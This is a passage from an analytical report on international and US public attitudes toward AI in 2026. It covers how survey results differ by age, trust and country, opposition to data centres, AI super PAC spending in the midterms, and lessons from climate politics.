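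| Japan | 14% | 38% | 24 |
| Australia | 42% | 57% | 15 |
| Canada | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 46% | 15 |
| Germany | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| United States | 47% | 54% | 7 |

The age gap in the United States is small because young Americans were unusually worried. At 47%, they were the most concerned young adults in any of the countries with a clear age gap, whereas older Americans were less concerned than older people in Greece, Brazil, Italy or Australia. Concern was 33 points higher in the United States than in Japan among people under 35, and 16 points higher among those aged 50 and over. Any explanation of why Americans worry more than people in Asia therefore has to account for the larger difference among the young.

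India, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey, Kenya and Nigeria had no statistically significant age gap in concern about AI. In most of these countries, fairly few people of any age had heard a lot about AI. South Korea was an exception, where 52% of younger adults had heard a lot, compared with 6% of those over 50.

Education also matters more abroad than it seems to in the United States. In about half of Pew's countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, while in recent American surveys graduates and non-graduates saw about the same risk. Pew's less-educated group in middle-income countries had not finished upper secondary school, but in rich countries it also included people who had finished it and gone no further. In several countries, less-educated people were also less likely to answer, so the true gap there is uncertain.

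The age pattern is different for questions about jobs. In the European Commission's spring 2026 survey, younger, poorer and less-educated people feared losing work to AI the most. The Next Web compared this with the rise in concern among young Americans and concluded that Europe and America look the same.

The American and European patterns are only partly alike. Poorer Americans also worry more about jobs, but young American workers were not clearly more afraid for their own jobs than older workers were, and office workers were more afraid than manual workers. The rise among young Americans was also in general concern about AI, and young Europeans were less concerned than their elders in all nine EU countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. Young Europeans may fear for their work while still liking AI more than older Europeans do. The Commission's survey came a year after Pew's, so they may also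 have changed their minds in between, as young Americans did.

According to The Next Web, about 54% of European respondents used AI in some form, but only about 27% of workers used it in their jobs. Respondents' fear of displacement was therefore more likely to come from news or a weak job market than from seeing AI do their own tasks.

### Exposure: more contact, less worry?

In the Melbourne figures, Indians and Chinese used AI most and expected the most from it, while Australians and Canadians used it least and expected little. Use and expectations were also low in Japan. This pattern fits the idea that using AI reassures people, but people may also use AI more because they expect more from it. In addition, online panels inflate use in India and probably in China.

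In Pew's survey of 25 countries, people in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI (the correlation with GDP per person is 0.81). Countries where more people had heard a lot also tended to have more people who were more concerned than excited, with a correlation of 0.36. With so few countries, any correlation weaker than about 0.40 could easily be due to chance, and this one falls to 0.23 if people who gave no answer are left out. Awareness has almost no correlation with excitement (−0.12).

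Within a country, however, people who have heard more about AI are often more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

These findings don't contradict each other, because a pattern across countries doesn't have to hold among the people within each country. Assuming that it does is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

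| | Have heard a lot | Concerned, among those who have | Concerned, among the rest | Concerned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| Country B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 23% |

In both countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are 10 points less concerned than other people in the same country. But Country A, where more people have heard a lot, is 26 points more concerned than the other country, because some other factor raises concern among everyone there. Comparing only the national totals would wrongly suggest that hearing about AI makes people more concerned.

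Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of this problem, since a country's culture changes slowly. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% across the 17 countries in both Melbourne surveys, while use at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience taught people about AI's limits. If that explains the increase in worry, worry should have risen most where use rose most, but it did not. In Finland, the share of employees using AI rose only from 56% to 57%, yet average worry rose from 2.4 to 2.9. In the United States, use rose from 37% to 66% and worry from 2.6 to 3.0. News about AI reached both countries and could explain both increases in worry.

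It isn't clear whether opinion as a whole got worse. The Melbourne team found fewer people saying that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with a fall from 71% to 44% in Brazil. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using Ipsos data, reports that the share of people who agree that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks rose in many of 30 countries between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos asks about products and services, whereas the Melbourne comparison included AI that helps to diagnose patients or choose whom to hire. People may have come to like AI products more while becoming warier of letting AI influence important decisions.

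Contact with AI will also explain less of the difference between countries as more people use AI. In a January survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year.

### Interests: growth, wages and a national AI industry

The most persuasive version of the interests explanation is that AI offers more to people who have less. A chatbot that gives medical advice could matter far more in a town with no doctors than in a town with ten. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about health care, and found that 82% of people in emerging economies had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. People in fast-growing economies may also have learned to associate new technology with higher wages. Ipsos found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where most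 people thought it would help their economy.

The Ipsos result is weaker evidence than it appears, because expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI, and the two would be expected to go together. National income doesn't depend on opinion, but it is a poor guide to concern in Pew's survey. Kenya and Sweden had the same level of concern (31%), and concern in Brazil was almost as high as in the United States. Economic growth is also a poor explanation for Japan's result, since its economy has grown slowly for decades.

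Having a national AI industry doesn't seem to reassure people either. American companies lead the world in AI, yet Americans are at the top of Pew's ranking, while South Korea, which makes much of the memory used in AI computers, is at the bottom. Most people in either country own no part of these companies, and an industry can make a few people rich while others expect to lose their jobs or pay higher electricity bills.

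Jobs alone don't easily explain attitudes in India. Its large outsourcing industry does office work that language models are good at, and Jacobs' highly educated Indian respondents were unusually worried about automation, yet the country as a whole was among the least concerned. These findings can both be true if only a small share of Indians have jobs that a chatbot could do and most have no firm view of chatbots.

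### Values: trust, religion and technology

Trust in government predicts concern better than awareness does. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being more concerned than excited is −0.51. Excluding people who gave no answer hardly changes it, but excluding India, where trust is exceptionally high, weakens it to −0.42. Greece has the lowest trust (22%) and is among the most concerned countries.

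Unlike awareness, trust in regulation is related to attitudes toward AI in the same direction within countries as between them. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In South Korea, 66% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 40% of the concerned group. This makes trust a more plausible cause than awareness, though liking AI could also lead people to trust regulators, because they may see fewer things a regulator could get wrong.

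Yet trust explains little of the gap between Asian and English-speaking countries. In Pew's data, each extra 10 points of trust goes with about 3.4 points less concern. Trust averaged 65% in the four Asian countries and 58% in the four English-speaking ones, which would account for a gap in concern of about 2 points, but the actual gap is 22. Canadians and Australians trust their own countries more than South Koreans trust theirs, yet are far more worried. Trust is lower in Japan (41%) than in the United States (44%). The Melbourne figures on whether current laws are adequate suggest that trust plays a larger role in India and China, but none in Japan.

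People in different countries also agree more about regulating AI than about AI itself. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, including majorities in almost every country. Clear majorities in all 47 countries supported international laws. Trusting a government to regulate AI evidently doesn't make people think regulation is unnecessary.

Neither survey's published results compare believers with non-believers, and the national figures show no obvious pattern by religiosity. Nigeria is one of the most religious countries in Pew's survey and Japan one of the least, but similar shares were mainly concerned about AI (24% in Nigeria and 28% in Japan). Optimism about technology in general would be a better candidate explanation, but no one has measured it separately from optimism about AI. The Melbourne survey measured optimism about AI, which is part of the difference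 that needs explaining.

Shared media may help explain why people in English-speaking countries with different governments and economies give such similar answers. People in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom can read American reporting on AI, follow the same arguments online and watch the same films without translation. This can't be the only source of worry, because Italians and Brazilians are just as concerned. Comparing English- and French-speaking Canadians, who share a national government but follow different media, would be a good way to test the explanation.

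## From attitudes to policy coalitions

Worried people form a coalition when they agree on a demand, care enough to act on it, and have the organisation and money to press it. By December 2026, most Americans agreed that AI companies should face safety rules, but few voted on the issue. The campaigns that won most often were about data centres.

### Agreement on policy

Independent safety standards had the widest support among the demands for limits on AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed them and 9% were opposed. Far fewer, 30%, wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

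While 86% of Americans wanted safety standards, 77% wanted a slower pace or a halt, so at least 63% (86 + 77 − 100) wanted both. Less than a third of the public supports a halt. For a majority, its supporters would need many of the people who want only a slowdown, and safety standards are the obvious compromise. In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell sharply when respondents could choose mandatory safety measures instead.

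The next table compares support by party and age. The first three rows come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys, where the youngest group is aged 18 to 29. The rest come from the AI Policy Institute's poll of likely voters, where the youngest group is aged 18 to 34.

| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest group | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 74% | 70% |
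| Oppose new data centres in own area | 69% | 54% | 70% | 57% |
| Federal government, not the states, should lead on AI rules | 57% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| Support government testing of AI models for security risks | 56% | 65% | 51% | 64% |
| Support a formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | 44% | 74% |
| Prefer compulsory to voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 50% | 74% |
| Prefer government review, as for new drugs, to company testing | 76% | 64% | 53% | 79% |

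Which party supported safety rules more depended on the question. Republicans were 9 points more supportive when the AI Policy Institute described tests that the federal government, under President Trump, was already carrying out with AI companies. Democrats were 12 points more likely to choose government review over relying mainly on companies. Chance could plausibly explain a party gap smaller than about 9 or 10 points in this poll, so the Republican lead is borderline. One possible explanation for the pattern is that people judge a rule partly by who proposes it.

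The two surveys found opposite age patterns. The AI Policy Institute found older voters 30 points more supportive of a formal safety review, while Annenberg found young adults slightly more likely to say that the government had done too little. Distrust of the Trump administration doesn't explain the institute's result, because 63% of its youngest group and 60% of its oldest disapproved of the president. Because the institute used a non-random online sample, Annenberg's small gap is more believable. But the questions also differ, and a young person could want more regulation without wanting officials to decide which models people may use.

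In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI rules, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. These figures don't show public support for a national rulebook that would override state laws, which parts of the AI industry want. The survey had no question about whether Congress should cancel state laws, and someone who wants strong federal rules may want to keep state rules until federal ones exist. Senators of both parties were wary of leaving a gap, and in July 2025 they voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

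### Opposition to data centres

With data centres, general unease became a demand that local officials could grant or refuse. In the Annenberg surveys, the 12-point rise in opposition to new data centres nearby came entirely from strong opposition, which grew from 31% to 44%. Strong opposition rose 12 points among Republicans and 17 among Democrats. The people who answered both surveys shifted by about the same amount as the full samples, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise.

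Opposition to nearby data centers grew most among people aged 65 and over, from 41% to 57%, which narrowed the age gap slightly. Heavy AI users were almost as opposed as non-users (60% against 64%), so many opponents evidently find AI useful.

Their reasons are mostly practical. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about electricity, water, noise and land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over pollution and utility bills, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. A Texas community organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural residents saw the people closing their schools give billions to data centres.

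Local people also see little to gain. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus-group participants describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When told that data centres help run services such as GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine.

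On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, though Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two exceptions. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and a Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

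These communities aren't a random sample of the country, since people are more likely to demand a vote after a developer has shown interest. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. But opposition there extended beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell reports an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

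This is the best evidence of a working cross-party coalition on anything related to AI, but it covers only part of what worries people. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can build in another state, so local bans do little to address fears of losing control of AI unless they become common enough to limit developers' computing power. Some communities also want the investment. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told Newsweek that he didn't think a nationwide ban on data centres was a good idea.

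### Why concern rarely decides votes

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Jain reports that nearly all of them, 25% of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so, about 60 of the 3,008 people polled, ranked it in their top two. Another 4% of the sample ranked AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, so most voters who prioritize AI seem to be motivated by something else.

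Polls around the election differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected several October polls in which almost nobody ranked AI as the top issue, and Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, got a similar result after the vote. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which more than half of voters considered data centres a major factor.

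| Poll, October–November 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| Exit polls | How much data centres mattered to your vote | Over half said they were a major factor |

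These results are compatible because a voter can call ten issues major factors but can choose only one as the most important. Some concern about AI is also counted under other issues. Reason argues that voters object to data centres mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, and someone with that fear would probably name the cost of living as their top issue.

A small group can still matter if it votes as a bloc. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety campaign network Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". If 1% of the electorate votes on AI alone, and a candidate wins three-quarters of this group instead of half, the candidate's lead over the opponent grows by half a percentage point (1% × (75% − 25%)). That would decide only very close races, though a candidate who assembles several such groups could gain more. Hashim and colleagues point out that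 gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet have had enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

Events could also raise AI's salience quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. AI could likewise start to matter more to voters if it caused a disaster or a wave of layoffs. There is a small sign of this in The Argument's poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most contact with AI.

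### Who has organised, and for what

The best-funded campaigns come from the AI industry, which is divided over regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for each party.

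Public First therefore brings people who worry about AI together with a company that builds it. They can agree on safety standards more easily than on a halt, because a company can meet a standard and keep developing AI. Anthropic can hardly oppose data centres either, because its products depend on them. Nick Penniman, whose organisation Issue One works with both parties on political reform, suspects that some AI companies want rules that don't constrain them much.

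Staff at AI companies have organised separately from their employers. Their July petition asks for tools to control the pace of AI development, which goes further than testing each model before release. The petition gives their concern some authority, but unlike the super PACs, it doesn't fund candidates or pressure legislators for months.

The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, wants stronger AI regulation. In a North Carolina congressional race, it spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and the Democrat won. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared spending years in training and taking on debt for jobs that AI would then eliminate.

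But people who fear for their jobs don't yet agree on what to demand. When asked what politicians should offer workers, Mamo said he didn't think there was "a robust policy response" yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs due to AI, but such rules are hard to enforce when an employer can give another reason for cutting staff. Economists and the public also disagree about larger measures, such as a universal basic income.

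Parents have a clearer demand and sympathetic politicians in both parties. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee. A month later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Penniman said he understood the case for starting with children but thought AI was moving too fast for a gradual approach. He wants a federal agency to test systems before companies release them, and laws that make companies liable for harm.

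Religious figures have supported some of the most restrictive proposals. Paolo Benanti, a Catholic friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations, also signed. The statement shows that a strict demand can attract people with very different politics, but signing it requires much less of them than working together on a bill.

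These groups can therefore agree that AI needs more rules but want laws that would do little for the others. Testing models for dangerous abilities wouldn't save an accountant's job, and taxing data centres wouldn't stop a chatbot from harming a teenager. Persily similarly thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. A broad law could offer something to every group, but it would also give more companies a reason to oppose it.

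### Campaign money and the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The biggest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

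The AI industry's losses in November were smaller than the combined super PAC spending suggests. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio, where AI regulation was not the donors' main concern. AI groups lost much smaller sums, such as the $4 million to $5 million they spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

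Party explains these results better than candidates' positions on AI do. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands. According to Stan, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Public First, for example, spent $960,000 in a primary to support a Republican who went on to lose in Alabama. Voters were rejecting Republicans, so the losses can't show how many voters were also rejecting AI companies.

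It is unclear whether data centres helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with tough positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, and voters can prefer a party's position on data centres without that being why they vote for the party.

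Reason, by contrast, reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats found it hard to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been quicker to try a new message. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives no sign that the message won many votes. The CBS exit polls give no sign of this either, because most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

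An industry can also influence legislation despite losing elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same strategy among cryptocurrency super PACs, which give modest sums to candidates almost certain to win. The money makes the PACs' record look better and rewards industry-friendly politicians, who will help write the rules regardless of the results in competitive races.

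### Four forecasts

The evidence so far is consistent with very different futures. The most hopeful one for supporters of regulation is a lasting majority across both parties. A majority of Republicans already say the government has done too little, and their opposition to local data centres grew quickly even though, as Reason notes, Trump was perhaps the only national politician praising them. Each party also has its own reasons to support limits on AI companies, so a conservative parent and a liberal environmentalist can both back them without agreeing on anything else. Republicans used the issue too, and one Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

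The parties could instead sort into opposing camps, as the recent reversal in partisan concern suggests. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governor races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). If a Democratic Congress now passes AI bills and Trump opposes them, voters will get much clearer signals than they had at the start of 2026. Some Republicans may then decide that AI regulation is a Democratic cause, even if they still don't want data centres near their homes.

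A generational divide would set young adults who expect to lose from AI against older people with pensions and investments. Young adults are the most strongly opposed to local data centres (55%, compared with 38% of those 65 and over), and they have the most years of work ahead of them. They are also not firmly attached to either party. In the Axios youth poll, 26% trusted Democrats more on the cost of living, 22% trusted Republicans more, and a larger share chose "neither". PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that young voters were less likely to support House Republicans in 2026 than they had been to support Trump in 2024. A politician who connected AI with jobs and rent might win many of them over.

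Finally, widespread but mild concern could lose to a well-organised industry. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. AI companies can employ lobbyists for years, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Most worried voters never write to a politician about AI. The industry could succeed by weakening safety standards, which few voters would notice, without persuading the 86% who want them.

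### What happened with climate change

Climate change offers a way to test these forecasts. As with advanced AI, many people worry about a large harm that lies mostly in the future, few of them base their vote on it, and wealthy companies have a lot to lose from strict rules.

The history of opinion on climate change supports the forecast that attitudes will sort by party. In 1997, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found that by 2008 the share had risen to about three-quarters among Democrats and fallen to about four in ten among Republicans. Later research by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula linked growing Republican scepticism to news coverage of Democratic politicians' messages about climate. So a party that adopts a popular cause can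 drive away some of the other party's supporters, and similar views in one year don't guarantee a lasting alliance.

National policy then changed with control of the government. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits in 2025 with no Democratic votes. Large majorities of Americans had supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant for years, but Congress never set a national limit on emissions. This also fits the forecast that mild concern will lose to organised industry. The two forecasts are compatible, because an industry that can win over one party doesn't need to win over the public.

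Local costs have had a different effect in Ontario, where the provincial government promoted wind power that most people supported in general. The political scientist Leah Stokes found that the governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in areas near wind turbines, an effect that reached about three kilometres. People who bore a visible cost punished the government, and those who benefited slightly didn't reward it enough to compensate. Such local opponents were an obstacle to climate policy, and people who live near planned data centres may be a more serious problem for AI companies than millions of people who are vaguely worried about superintelligence.

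Cohort replacement did little to change American climate policy. The partisan gap opened in 11 years, when only about one adult in six would have been replaced. Replacement would have raised the share of Democrats who believed that global warming had begun by about 17 points even if every new Democrat had believed it and every departing one had not. The share rose by nearly 30 points, so people must have changed their minds or their party. Younger Republicans have also tended to support climate action more than older ones, but no Republican voted for the 2022 law.

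A longitudinal study of 56,513 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2018, by Taciano Milfont and colleagues, supports this. Younger people were more likely to accept that climate change is real and caused by humans, but belief grew at a similar rate in every birth cohort, and this shared growth accounted for most of the change.

The same calculation for AI gives an even smaller effect. If about 15% of adults are replaced in a decade, and the newcomers differ from those who leave as much as Annenberg's youngest group differs from its oldest, opposition to local data centres would rise by about 2 points (0.15 × 13). That is about a sixth of the rise in opposition to data centres over four months in 2026. The share who think that the government has done too little would rise by less than one point. Young adults could still influence policy by organising or voting in larger numbers, but population turnover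 would hardly change majority opinion before the next few generations of AI systems arrive.

The record of climate politics suggests that local limits on data centres can keep support in both parties, because the drawbacks are visible whoever is president. Federal safety rules look more likely to divide the parties, or to pass in a weak form that the industry can accept. The comparison is imperfect, because AI companies are already divided and data-centre opponents have won quickly.

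The new Congress will be an early test. Democrats can hold hearings without Republican help, and Representative Greg Casar said before the election that they would call in the heads of AI companies. Passing laws is harder because overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Compulsory safety testing would therefore require either the president's signature or the votes of many Republicans.
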